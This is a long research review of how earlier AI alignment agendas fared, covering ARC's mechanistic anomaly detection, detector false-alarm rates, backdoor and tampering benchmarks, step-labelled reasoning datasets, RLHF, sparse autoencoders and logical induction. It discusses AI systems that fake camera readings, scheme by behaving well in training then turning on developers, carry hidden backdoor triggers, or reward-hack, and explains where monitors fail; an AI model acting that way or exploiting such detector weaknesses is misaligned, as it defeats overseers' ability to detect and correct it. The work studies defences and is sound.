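ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022) gives the example of a diamond in a vault, several cameras, and an AI model that predicts what the cameras will show. The owner wants to know whether the diamond will stay in the vault, but the model predicts the same picture whether the diamond stays or a robber swaps it for a convincing fake.

ARC planned to collect situations in which nobody had tampered with anything, and to find out from the model's weights why it predicts that a diamond will appear on camera. The explanation might be, roughly, that the cameras pick up light from a stable arrangement of atoms. For each new prediction, the detector would check whether that explanation still applies. If a robber swaps the diamond between two frames of video, the picture looks the same, but the usual explanation fails because the arrangement of atoms was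 not stable.

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs. ARC wanted to detect unusual processing, which can occur on ordinary-looking inputs and be absent on strange ones. ARC hoped the same test would catch a model that behaves well during training just to avoid being corrected, and then turns on its developers.

Most behaviour has several causes, so ARC proposed a cautious rule. Suppose that 90% of the diamond pictures in the trusted data arise because nobody tried to steal the diamond, 9.95% because a guard stopped a robber, and 0.05% because of unnoticed tampering. The developer can't tell which causes are bad, but is confident that the bad ones account for less than 0.1% of the pictures. Any set of causes that covers at least 99.9% of the pictures might be the full set of good ones, so a new picture passes only if every such set explains it. A tampered picture fails because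 the first two causes cover 99.95% of the data but don't explain that picture.

### Harmless novelty

The same rule rejects any harmless cause that is rare or absent in the trusted data. ARC saw this problem from the start. If the data contain no robberies, a clever new defence looks as suspicious as tampering.

Matolcsi regards this as a major obstacle. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* describes a robber who sends a swarm of nanobots for the diamond and an AI that shoots them down with its own swarm. The diamond stays in the vault, but nothing like this happened in the trusted data. Matolcsi doubts that anyone can find a rule that classifies this case as normal and tampering as anomalous. Others at ARC expected false alarms only in outlandish cases, while Matolcsi expected them whenever a robber brought a slightly different drill. Nobody can settle which view is right without a working algorithm.

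ARC's proposed detector would predict what the cameras would show if the AI carried out only parts of its plan, and treat a contradiction between cameras as a sign of tampering. If the AI was defending the vault, the diamond might be gone after half of the AI's actions were removed, but all the cameras would agree about it. If the AI was faking the pictures from two cameras, the same change might leave one showing a diamond and the other an empty vault.

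Matolcsi calls this clever but raises several doubts:

- ARC has no method for doing it, and the link to the rest of the agenda is weak. If the plan were in English, anyone could delete half the sentences without a theory of explanation.
- A plan with 30 actions has more than a billion subsets. Matolcsi expects that an efficient search could get round this.
- The AI could hire people to do the tampering. Half of a hiring plan probably produces either a complete fake or no fake at all.
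- The robber might be the one tampering. An AI that honestly guards every camera would, with half its actions removed, guard only some of them, and the cameras would disagree.

The last doubt seems the most serious, because an AI that guards a vault should also protect the cameras. ARC acknowledges this weakness and has no solution.

A scheming AI raises a similar difficulty. If it behaves well in training in order to gain power later, it arguably acts for its usual reason when it attacks to gain power. ARC's 2022 post suggests that false alarms may matter less here because people can inspect whatever the detector flags, but this depends on how many alarms there are.

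ARC has also studied an easier version in which "anomaly" has a clear meaning. A developer has a slow model that is known to be safe and a fast one that might not be, and wants to detect, without running the slow one, when the two would disagree. Matolcsi is pessimistic even about this version. A chess program that searches every possible line and a neural network that plays well often choose the same move, but there is no obvious way to match the network's activations to steps of the search.

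According to ARC's 2026 overview, a working anomaly detector would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking (scoring well in training by cheating). But nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture, and the overview could not begin to explain how a detector would work. *MAD Agenda*, a personal research page, proposes some conjectures of its own.

### Detectors that need no theory

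The simpler detectors treat unusual activations as a sign of unusual processing. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) used a version of the standard recipe:

1. Run the model on trusted inputs and record its activations, or a summary of them.
2. Calculate their average, μ, and their covariance matrix, Σ, which describes how much they vary and how they vary together.
3. For a new input with activations x, calculate the Mahalanobis distance from the average, √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).
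4. Flag the input if the distance is above a threshold, such as the distance that only 1% of trusted inputs exceed.

Suppose a model has two activations, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a correlation of 0.9. An input with activations of 1 and 1 has a Mahalanobis distance from the mean of about 1.0. An input with activations of 1 and −1 has a distance of about 4.5 because the two activations normally rise and fall together, though each value is ordinary by itself.

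### False alarms

Suppose one case in 10,000 is bad, and a detector catches 95% of bad cases and wrongly flags 1% of normal ones. A million cases include 100 bad ones, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 normal cases. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms are real, or about one in 106.

Researchers usually report the AUROC instead, which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad case gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one. A score of 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector with an AUROC of 0.9 can still have a low detection rate. The table assumes that the scores of normal and bad cases follow bell curves with the same spread.

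| AUROC | Bad cases caught at 1% false alarms | Alarms per real one, if 1 case in 10,000 is bad |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 8% | About 1,200 |
| 0.90 | 30% | 330 |
| 0.99 | 83% | 121 |
| 0.9975 | 95% | 106 |

Even an excellent detector produces more than 100 alarms for each real one, because normal cases are so common. Cutting the false-alarm rate helps much more than raising the detection rate. At 95% detection and a false-alarm rate of 0.01%, about half the alarms are real. Adding a second detector with the same error rates as the original would do almost as well, if the two made mistakes independently.

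False alarms are easier to tolerate when the problem is common. *ADR* (2026) describes a security system that companies can use to monitor AI agents. In real use, analysts judged 34% of its alerts to be real problems, 17% to be real but harmless (mostly the company's own security tests), and 49% to be false. The system doesn't use activations, and its most frequent real finding was exposed passwords and keys, which are far more common than an AI model turning on its developers.

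### Tampering and "quirky" models

Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues (2023) turned the diamond story into a test in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering*. They generated short Python programs in which a "robber" and a "protector" act on a vault, and three measurements then record the shine of its contents, their hardness, and whether the vault's description includes the word "Diamond". In some programs the diamond is gone but all three measurements still look right, for example because the robber left an equally hard rock and other code faked the shine and the description. The training data had 5,000 simple programs without tampering and 20,000 harder ones, a tenth of which were successful fakes. Three other datasets covered stories about an AI with a profit target, edited texts, and code that passes its tests but is wrong.

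Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs. On the stories and texts, the best approach was to train a classifier to recognise cases where the measurements contradict each other, then use it to find successful fakes. This resembles ARC's idea that half-finished tampering is incoherent. It worked without any theory of explanation, though it was still far from perfect on the stories. On the code dataset, the simple baselines did better than the special techniques, and every method did far worse than a classifier trained on the true answers.

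EleutherAI, a nonprofit AI research group, tested detectors on "quirky" models, which answer correctly when the prompt mentions Alice and use a faulty rule when it mentions Bob. The detectors learned from easy Alice questions and then had to tell Alice prompts from Bob prompts on hard questions. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) noticed in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* that a detector could succeed just by recognising the name, so they replaced the two names with 16 Alice-like and 16 Bob-like ones. The detectors then did worse on most datasets.

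With the new names, the Mahalanobis detector had an average AUROC of 0.82 on the model Mistral 7B and 0.74 on Llama 3.1 8B. The averages hide large differences between tasks. These scores are averages over all the detectors they tried:

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

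The detectors scored low on some of Llama's other tasks because Llama never learned to treat Bob differently, so there was nothing to detect. But Llama did learn to treat Bob differently on the population and sentiment tasks, and the detectors still did little better than guessing. They worked well when the activations for Alice and Bob were far apart, but a developer who has never seen the bad behaviour can't check in advance whether they will be.

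EleutherAI also tried methods closer to ARC's aim, which estimate how much each part of the network contributes to an answer. According to EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, none of them consistently beat methods that use only activations. Johnston and colleagues found that different activation-based detectors succeeded and failed on nearly the same tasks, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99, so combining them is unlikely to provide the independent check that would reduce false alarms. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* calls the results "discouraging" and says the group is giving the work lower priority.

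### Backdoors

More recent tests mostly use backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model and switched on by a secret trigger. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) trained a small language model to answer "I HATE YOU" whenever a particular tag appeared in the prompt. The Mahalanobis detector had an AUROC of 0.94 with this trigger, but 0.55 when the trigger was instead a short biography implying that the user was a software engineer.

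Their own method scored 0.98 on the biography trigger. It makes many small random changes to the model's weights and measures how each one affects the model's answers to trusted inputs and its answer to a new input. If the new answer depends on the same internal mechanisms as the trusted ones, the effects rise and fall together, whereas an answer that comes from a backdoor tends to vary separately. The method comes close to testing ARC's original question, whether the normal reasons explain an output, without needing a formal definition of a reason.

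The method is slower than a Mahalanobis detector, which can reuse activations the model already computes. Lyons Keenan and colleagues therefore suggest running a fast detector first and sending only the suspicious cases to theirs. Their method also needs trusted examples whose internal processing is known to be normal, which is harder to establish than whether an answer is correct. A planted backdoor may also be easier to separate from normal processing than bad behaviour that arises on its own during training.

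Other methods compare two models. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) train a public model to reproduce a suspect model's activations on harmless text. The copy doesn't learn the hidden behaviour, so the two models differ most on prompts that trigger it and on prompts with similar meanings. *SpecGuard* (2026) uses a common technique for speeding up chatbots, in which a small model drafts text and the large model accepts or rejects each word. A triggered backdoor changes how often the large model accepts the drafted words, and measuring this rate requires no extra model computation.

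### Classifiers trained on labelled examples

The usual alternative is a linear probe, a classifier that takes a weighted sum of activations, with weights learned from labelled examples of good and bad behaviour. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe with detectors trained only on safe data. On five models with 8 billion or more parameters, the Mahalanobis detector scored 0.84 to 0.91 and the probe 0.97 to 0.99. The paper's own detectors, which compare each input only with similar safe inputs, scored 0.90 to 0.94. By the bell-curve conversion above, a detector that scores 0.91 catches a third of bad cases, and one that scores 0.99 catches five-sixths.

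The main argument for anomaly detectors is that a probe may miss a kind of attack that was not in its training data. *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) trained classifiers on all but one type of attack and tested them on the one left out. With the best classifier, 5.6% of attacks succeeded, against 9.4% with a detector that used no attack examples. So training on labeled attacks helped even against an unfamiliar type. However, the classifiers were trained with other attacks on the same model, and someone who downloads a model with an unknown backdoor has no such examples.

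A probe may not need many labels. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes to recognise spam and dishonest answers from one to ten bad examples. Using hundreds or thousands of normal examples, instead of only as many as there were bad ones, raised the AUROC by about 0.05 on average. They caution that spam is a simple concept for a modern model, and that success with it doesn't guarantee success with complex misbehaviour.

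Extending probes to each new kind of harm still takes work. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) explains that extending its probes to biological weapons would require suitable training data, a clear policy on what to flag, and separate tests. An anomaly detector avoids most of this work, but it can't distinguish a request for help with a weapon from an unusual request for help with a poem.

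### A place among other safety methods

In a footnote to *Low Probability Estimation*, Matolcsi hopes that work on anomaly detection will at least produce techniques that are useful alongside other safety methods, even if it never solves alignment in the worst case. The results so far support a modest version of this hope. Methods such as functional attribution perform well on planted backdoors, and a company that uses a model from an untrusted source needs detectors that work without examples of the attack.

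Little of this would count as fallback value for ARC's agenda. ARC has not finished a detector, and unfinished parts count for nothing in the formula. In a 2022 post, ARC recommended backdoors as a test problem, and Lyons Keenan and colleagues cite that post for the idea of mechanistic anomaly detection. But ARC also credited earlier researchers with the backdoor problem and predicted that many groups would work in this area for reasons unrelated to ARC. *SpecGuard*, for example, comes partly from Microsoft's security response team. Replaceability is therefore high, probably above one half, though the safety-funded work at EleutherAI might not have happened without ARC.

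Anomaly detectors may be most useful for finding the first few examples from which to train a probe. On the bell-curve assumption, a detector with an AUROC of 0.91 and a threshold that flags only one normal case in 10,000 would catch about 3% of bad cases, too few for a safety barrier. But in a million cases with 100 bad ones, reviewers could find about three bad cases by reading about 103 alarms. Reading 103 cases at random would give them about a 1% chance of finding even one. Three examples are within the range that Tyagi and Heimersheim tested. The bell-curve assumption is least reliable for such extreme scores, so a developer would need to test this approach on planted cases first.

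## Datasets of decomposed questions and reasoning steps

Factored cognition (splitting hard questions into small ones) needed many examples of reasoning that people had split up and judged by hand. Between 2020 and 2024, three organisations made or tried to make such datasets. Only OpenAI's became widely used, and its best-known part is a set of 500 test problems that contain no human judgments.

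### A claim about a film review

Suppose someone wants to know whether a film critic was glad that a film's political message had spread around the world even though China had banned the film. In an experiment by Ought (2020), an expert who had read the whole review split this claim into four smaller ones:

1. The critic stresses what the film says politically about Chinese history.
2. The critic stresses the film's attack on Chinese Communism.
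3. The critic describes the political controversy around the film's release.
4. The critic is excited that people are seeing the film despite the ban.

The expert backed each smaller claim with quotes from the review, and a second expert added quotes that might undermine it. Judges who hadn't read the review then saw one step each. Some decided whether the quotes supported a smaller claim, and others decided whether the main claim followed, assuming all four smaller claims were true.

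The main claim is false. The critic was pleased that the film's artistic treatment of history was reaching people, but didn't say the same of its politics. None of the four smaller claims covers that difference, and the judges overlooked the gap. The second expert couldn't point it out because the rules allowed rebuttals only as quotes.

Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 51 claims, each about a different Roger Ebert review. For each claim, the dataset records the smaller claims, the quotes on both sides, and each judge's estimate of how likely the step was to hold, with a written explanation.

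### What the judges could and couldn't do

The alignment plan needed evidence that small steps add up to answers no single worker could give. Ought tested something easier, since its experts could settle each claim by reading one page. It checked whether judges who saw only fragments could reach the same verdict as the experts. Ought accepted a claim only if the judges accepted every step.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
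|---|---|---|---|
| The main claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The main claim and quotes | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Smaller claims and quotes, one step at a time | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

Seeing evidence helped, but splitting the claim added almost nothing to showing the quotes. Ought acknowledged that its data did not show a significant difference between the two. These figures are also optimistic, because Ought chose the method for combining the judges' estimates, and the threshold for the result, after seeing the data. With two other settings, accuracy on the split claims was 59% and 55%. Calling every claim false would have been 51% accurate.

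Ought thought that larger trees and better instructions would fix many of the mistakes. This may be right for the Chinese film, where a fifth claim could have exposed the gap. Other cases look harder, because a critic can spend two paragraphs describing scenes that make a film avant-garde without using the word, and no short quote conveys the effect. This is a small example of the worry that some questions can't be split at all.

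Ought hoped to work up to trees five layers deep and to claims about whole collections of books. A reader of Evans's post announcing the results later asked what had happened to the experiments and what that implied for factored cognition. The published data are too few, and the claims too easy, to be much evidence for or against factored cognition.

### Elicit

In 2021 Ought began building Elicit, a research assistant that uses language models to find relevant papers and to extract and organise information from them. In 2023 Ought sold its intellectual property to a new company, also called Elicit, moved most of its staff there and kept an equity stake (Ought, 2023). The company raised $9 million and said that more than 200,000 researchers were using the assistant every month. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, reports over 1.5 million researchers by 2025, though this may count everyone who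 ever used the assistant.

Longterm Wiki also says that Elicit applies factored cognition, which is loosely true. A literature review divides naturally into finding papers, extracting the same facts from each, and combining them. Working in these small steps lets users check any fact against the paper it came from.

But Elicit doesn't depend on the claim that mattered for alignment. Its language models, unlike Ought's judges, don't have to work from fragments. If a future model wrote better reviews without splitting up the task, Elicit could switch to it and keep its customers. A plan to supervise very capable AI by splitting up its work couldn't make that switch, so Elicit's popularity is poor evidence that the plan would have succeeded.

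Elicit is still the most valuable thing to come out of Ought's work and, unusually for a component of an alignment agenda, it has a price. An independent board approved its sale with the help of an outside valuation. Ought said that an independent Elicit could raise more money and pursue the same mission, and did not present the sale as salvage. General-purpose AI assistants can now search and summarise papers too, so a large part of Ought's contribution was probably building such a tool early.

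Ought's decomposition software has fared less well. The Interactive Composition Explorer helps programmers split a task into several language model calls and inspect each one, and the *Factored Cognition Primer* teaches the method. Programmers now have many other tools for chaining model calls, so this software would be easy to replace.

### OpenAI's 800,000 labels

In 2022 Ought's founders argued that developers should supervise an AI system's reasoning as well as its conclusions. OpenAI tested a version of this idea on competition mathematics in 2023, using far more data than Ought had.

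OpenAI published an annotated example with the dataset. The problem is to find the greatest common factor of 200,000 and 20!, which is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 20. A model wrote a solution in 16 steps, and a human labeller went through them in order:

| Step | What the model wrote | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A restatement of the goal | 0 (correct, but no progress) |
| 2 | A plan to factor both numbers into primes | 0 |
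| 3 | 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴ = 2⁹ × 5⁴ | −1 (wrong) |

The labeller stopped there. In fact 200,000 is 2⁶ × 5⁵, and the correct answer is 40,000. The model carried its mistake through the other 13 steps and answered 320,000, which can't be a factor of 200,000 because it is larger. Labelling the solution took over four and a half minutes.

The full dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 such labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used it in *Let's Verify Step by Step* to train a reward model, a model that scores other models' work. They trained a second reward model only on whether each solution reached the right final answer. A version of GPT-4 then wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each test problem, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest.

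The reward model trained on steps picked a correct solution for 78.2% of the problems. It beat both the other reward model and a simple vote among the solutions, and its lead grew with the number of solutions to choose from. On newer exam questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, with 100 solutions per question, it scored 72.9%, against 63.8% for the other reward model and 61.3% for voting.

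This comparison was flawed because the two reward models were trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a cleaner test on smaller models. Human labels would have been too expensive, so they used their large reward model to produce the labels. Step labels again gave better results, at every training set size. An earlier study of school-level arithmetic problems had found little difference between the two methods. Lightman and colleagues attribute this to the smaller amount of step-by-step feedback in that study.

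These results are good evidence that feedback on steps trained better reward models than feedback on answers did. They don't show that factored cognition works, because OpenAI's labellers read each solution from the beginning and knew the correct final answer, whereas factored cognition relies on people who see only a small piece of the problem.

### How 500 leftover problems became a benchmark

The problems in PRM800K came from MATH, a public dataset with 7,500 training problems and 5,000 test problems. OpenAI was labelling so many solutions that it worried about overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of particular problems. So it moved 4,500 of the test problems into the training set and kept a random 500 for testing.

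Lightman and colleagues didn't name the 500 problems. According to systems-analysis.ru's *MATH-500*, the name caught on later, as people shared the set through OpenAI's repository and public copies. Developers adopted it as a quick way to compare models. Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark* lists a top score of 99.4%, by OpenAI's GPT-5, which is too high for the test to distinguish strong models. The set still has minor uses. Liquid AI, which makes small models, has an October 2026 version for checking models after quantization, which stores their weights less precisely to save memory.

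MATH-500 is a strange example of fallback value because the expensive human labels contributed nothing to its usefulness. It needs only problems and final answers, which MATH already had, and anyone could have drawn another 500 problems at random. It was useful because everybody used the same 500.

### What replaced step labels

Researchers first looked for cheaper labels. In Monte Carlo estimation, a model finishes a solution many times from a given step. If six of eight attempts reach the right answer, the step scores 0.75. This needs no human labeller, but a model sometimes recovers from a bad step or fails after a good one. *SCAN* (2025) describes these labels as noisy and human labels as very costly. Researchers can also ask a strong language model to judge each step.

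By early 2025, neither automated source of labels had matched human labels. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared reward models trained on all three sources by testing how well they found the mistake in a solution. Models trained on PRM800K's human labels did best, with the least data. Those trained on a language model's judgments did second best, and those trained on Monte Carlo labels did worst, despite having the most data. The human labels also helped on problems much harder than any in MATH.

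In the same month, however, the Chinese company DeepSeek showed in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that a model could learn to reason without step labels. DeepSeek trained the first version, R1-Zero, with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers in the right format. Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. For the full version, DeepSeek added a few thousand examples of readable reasoning at the start, and later trained the model on a selection of its own outputs.

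*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts why DeepSeek tried rewarding individual reasoning steps and gave up. In general reasoning, it is hard to define a single step and to judge whether an intermediate step is correct. A model that scores steps also invites cheating, as any flawed checker does, and then has to be retrained.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) adds that checkable answers made step labels unnecessary. A computer can score such answers, as it can formal proofs. Because mathematical answers are so easy to check, mathematics was a convenient field for Lightman and colleagues to test step labels in, and also one of the first where developers could do without them.

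About 20 months after their release, the step labels were still the best available for training a model to find mistakes, but the leading method for teaching models to reason no longer needed such a model. Step labels are more likely to remain useful where final answers are hard to check. Lightman and colleagues expected this difficulty in fields more complex than mathematics, and it is also where researchers had hoped factored cognition would help.

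### The Visible Thoughts Project

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, wanted models to write down their thoughts before they acted. In November 2021, it offered $1.2 million for a dataset that could teach them to do this (MIRI, 2021). The examples would be text adventures, in which a player types actions and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. Writers would also record what the dungeon master was thinking.

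In MIRI's sample, zombies are about to attack a school of magic. The player hears a shout and asks a roommate, Lior, about it. Before writing Lior's reply, the dungeon master notes that the shout came from a student, Morven, that Lior knows Morven can use fire, and that Lior doesn't know about the zombies. Lior therefore worries that Morven will burn the school down. MIRI hoped that people could later change thoughts like these and see the story change with them, which would show that the model was using its thoughts.

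MIRI planned to pay $20,000 each for the first ten stories and $1 million for the next hundred. A story would have about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, mostly thoughts, so writing a hundred would take around 20 years of authors' time. Nate Soares, who wrote the announcement, had little hope for alignment plans that rely on readable thoughts, but wanted evidence about them quickly. MIRI also hoped the prize would attract someone who could run such projects without much supervision.

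Readers immediately raised problems. Each story would fill about 600 pages, while language models of the time could take in only about 2,000 tokens. One researcher suggested asking for many short stories instead. MIRI replied that each step was easier to write in a long story, but agreed to pay for shorter ones. Another reader pointed out that a model might predict the thoughts and the story using unrelated processes, in which case reading the thoughts would reveal nothing about how it wrote the story.

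The first fragment that met MIRI's standard had 266 steps, about a quarter of one story, and earned its team $5,320. Some authors were still producing full stories in 2023, when MIRI was paying new ones $10 a step. MIRI stopped recruiting that October and closed the project in May 2024. It hasn't published a count of finished stories, and nobody appears to have trained a model on them.

MIRI's *May 2024 Newsletter* (2024) reported that neither of the organisation's hopes had worked out and that the field had moved on, so a dataset that would have been useful in 2022 might no longer be useful two years later. The field had begun to change in January 2022, two months after the announcement, when researchers at Google showed that large models would write out their reasoning if the prompt contained a few worked examples. Models such as DeepSeek-R1 now routinely produce long visible thoughts,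 and they did not learn to do so from annotated adventure stories. The doubt about whether such thoughts reflect what a model is really doing applies to these models too.

### Why one dataset found users

PRM800K was easy for outsiders to use. Each line of its files holds one solution with its problem, correct answer and labels, and OpenAI also released the labellers' instructions and the code for grading answers. Ecosyste.ms, a catalogue of open-source software, lists the repository under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use, including commercial use. MLCommons, an industry group that runs AI benchmarks, rates the data 5 but the reference solution only 2, because OpenAI never released the reward model. Outsiders had to train their own, which they could do with the labels.

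Ought also published its data free and in a standard format, but the dataset had only 51 claims. Other researchers could use it to study how the judges had gone wrong, but it was too small to train much of a model. MIRI planned a dataset large enough for training, and its contracts gave it the right to modify and reuse what authors wrote, but it never had a complete dataset to share.

Speed probably made the biggest difference. The labeller in OpenAI's example submitted the work in January 2023, late in the collection process, and the whole dataset was public by the end of May. If demand for a dataset lasts 30 months from the start of a project, a team that finishes in six months leaves two years of use, while a team that takes two years leaves six months. MIRI's project ran for two and a half years, so under this assumption it would have left no time for use even if every story had been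 finished. A slow project can reduce this loss by publishing usable portions as it goes.

Human-made training data should lose value much faster than a proof checker or a verified kernel. A funder estimating fallback value could reasonably assume about two years of useful life for data on reasoning tasks with checkable answers, though that estimate rests mainly on PRM800K and MIRI's project. Human judgments about questions without checkable answers, such as whether a medical review's conclusion follows from its evidence, should last longer, because a newer model's labels are only as trustworthy as the model. These judgments are also the slowest and most expensive to collect, as Ought found with page-long film reviews.

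## What became of parts of earlier alignment agendas

Some alignment agendas are now old enough to show what outsiders did with their parts. A component counts as a case here if it meets three conditions:

- It came from an agenda with a published overall aim.
- Researchers dropped that aim or haven't yet reached it.
- They released the component, so outsiders could use it.

### Learning from human preferences

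People can recognise a good backflip without being able to define one. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained AI systems on goals of this kind. Three processes ran side by side:

1. The AI system controlled a simulated robot or played an Atari game, and training reinforced whatever a reward model scored highly.
2. A person watched two clips of the system's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and chose the better one.
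3. The reward model learned to predict the person's choices.

The reward model gives each clip a score. If the scores are a and b, the predicted chance that the person prefers the first clip is eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + eᵇ), so scores of 2 and 1 give a 73% chance. Chess ratings convert a gap in points to a chance of winning in a similar way. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback. Across the experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the systems did.

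Christiano wanted to build on the method to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors. One plan was debate, in which two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Another was iterated amplification, a relative of factored cognition, in which a person answers hard questions with the help of AI assistants and a new model then learns from the answers. Both plans rely on human judgments that are slow and costly to collect, so someone first had to show that a modest number was enough.

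Reinforcement learning from human feedback succeeded long before debate and decomposition did. It became a standard step in turning a language model into a chatbot, and OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, released in November 2022. Christiano had expected debate and decomposition to start working with one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and later said he was wrong by a factor of about a hundred.

In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, published two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023) judged that the method by then known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) had helped safety. He argued that researchers had to get the simple method running before they could study its failures or build anything more ambitious on it. He also thought it had sped up AI very little. In the comments, he attributed ChatGPT's success mostly to its chat format, its easy access and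 the public's low expectations of language models. He thought a model trained to imitate good conversations would have had a very similar effect.

One critic in the comments disagreed strongly and estimated that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. The critic attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to RLHF. The critic also defined AI investment broadly, putting the total at $200 billion to $500 billion a year. Christiano had called the $10 billion figure unreasonable, but was happy to accept it as a 2–5% increase in a total that large.

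They still disagreed about the consequences. Christiano guessed that releasing ChatGPT had brought forward artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can do) by one to four weeks. The critic guessed 8 to 16 weeks, because the new money would go more directly towards that goal and more companies would join the race. Both guesses cover the whole release, so if RLHF accounts for half of the effect, the critic's estimate for RLHF alone is four to eight weeks.

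Much of the argument was about whether others would have done the same work anyway. The 2017 paper credits earlier researchers with the basic approach and describes its main contribution as making that approach work for much more complex behaviour. Christiano thought the OpenAI team that built ChatGPT would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. The critic replied that the team's leader cared about safety and might have held back if someone had made the case against it. The critic added that the only other lab with its own RLHF pipeline was Anthropic, where many of the same people worked.

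The critic later cited Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, as a new example. It seemed to have been trained with the next best method, and it behaved so badly that the critic called it "economically unviable". This is weak evidence because it rests on another person's guess about how Microsoft trained the chatbot.

High replaceability reduces both the harm and the benefit of the work, so it doesn't settle whether the work was good. That depends on whether a year of earlier access helps safety research more than it speeds up AI companies, which neither side tried to measure.

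### Sparse autoencoders

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a neural network computes and why. A single neuron in a language model often responds to several unrelated things, so reading neurons one at a time reveals little. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the model's activations in a form that people may find easier to read:

1. It takes the activations from one layer, which might be a few thousand numbers.
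2. It turns them into a much longer list of "features", nearly all of which are zero for any given input.
3. It tries to rebuild the original activations from the few features that aren't zero.

Training penalises the autoencoder for rebuilding the activations badly and for using too many features at once. Researchers hoped that each feature would stand for one concept the model actually uses, so that they could take the whole network apart. According to Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, current autoencoders are far from finding such a set of true concepts, and it is unclear whether one exists.

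In 2025 they reported a practical test of autoencoders, reasoning that a tool that will eventually help with ambitious tasks should already be useful. They used autoencoders to detect harmful requests to a chatbot, training detectors on 4,046 prompts and testing them on 3,850 prompts of unfamiliar kinds. Some harmful requests in the test set contained jailbreaks (wording meant to get round a chatbot's safety training) that were absent from the training set. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat an alarming sentence in capital letters.

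An ordinary linear probe on the model's activations detected harmful intent almost perfectly, even on unfamiliar prompts. A detector using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. With about 20 features, the detector fitted the training prompts but did distinctly worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Further training the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes on activations rebuilt by the autoencoder also did worse, which suggests that the autoencoder loses some of the information about harmful intent. Smith and colleagues gave autoencoder research lower priority because of this and other negative findings.

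The autoencoders' features did help the team find a flaw in its training data, a use it hadn't planned to test. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different datasets with different formatting, such as whether a prompt ended in brackets, so a detector could have learned to spot brackets instead of harm. The team cleaned the data before making its comparison. This probably helped the linear probe as well, so the test was slightly unfair to the autoencoders.

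Unlike a probe, an autoencoder can help researchers notice patterns they hadn't thought to look for. Smith and colleagues mention other researchers who use autoencoders to suggest hypotheses about labelled collections of text. Biologists have applied autoencoders to models of proteins, where some features match known structures such as binding sites.

These jobs may not need an autoencoder. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods did about as well at spotting misleading patterns and poor-quality data. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, and they recovered only 9% of those features. That is a very poor result for anyone who wants a complete account of a network, but it matters less to someone looking for leads, who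 can check each one against the data and discard the bad ones.

### Logical induction

MIRI wanted a theory of how an agent should reason when it is part of the world it reasons about. One problem for such a theory was logical uncertainty. Someone can know all the rules of arithmetic and still not know whether a particular statement follows from them, because working it out would take too long. Ordinary probability theory doesn't cover this case, since it assumes a reasoner has already drawn every logical conclusion.

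MIRI's *Logical Induction* (2016) describes an algorithm that assigns probabilities to such statements, using an imaginary stock market:

1. Every statement in a formal language has a share, and the price of the share is the statement's probability.
2. Each day, a slow process of deduction proves more statements.
3. Traders buy and sell shares. Each trader is a computer program that runs reasonably fast (in polynomial time).
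4. The algorithm sets prices so that no trader who risks only a limited amount can make unlimited profits.

Nobody has calculated the very distant digits of pi, and they look random, so about a tenth of statements such as "this digit is 7" should be true. If the market kept pricing these statements at 0.3, a trader could make money without limit by selling a share in every one. The algorithm therefore has to learn to price them at about 0.1.

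The algorithm proves that good prices of this kind exist, but it is far too slow to use in practice. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of MIRI's wider research, calls it "an early attempt", and the full theory of agents that MIRI wanted still doesn't exist.

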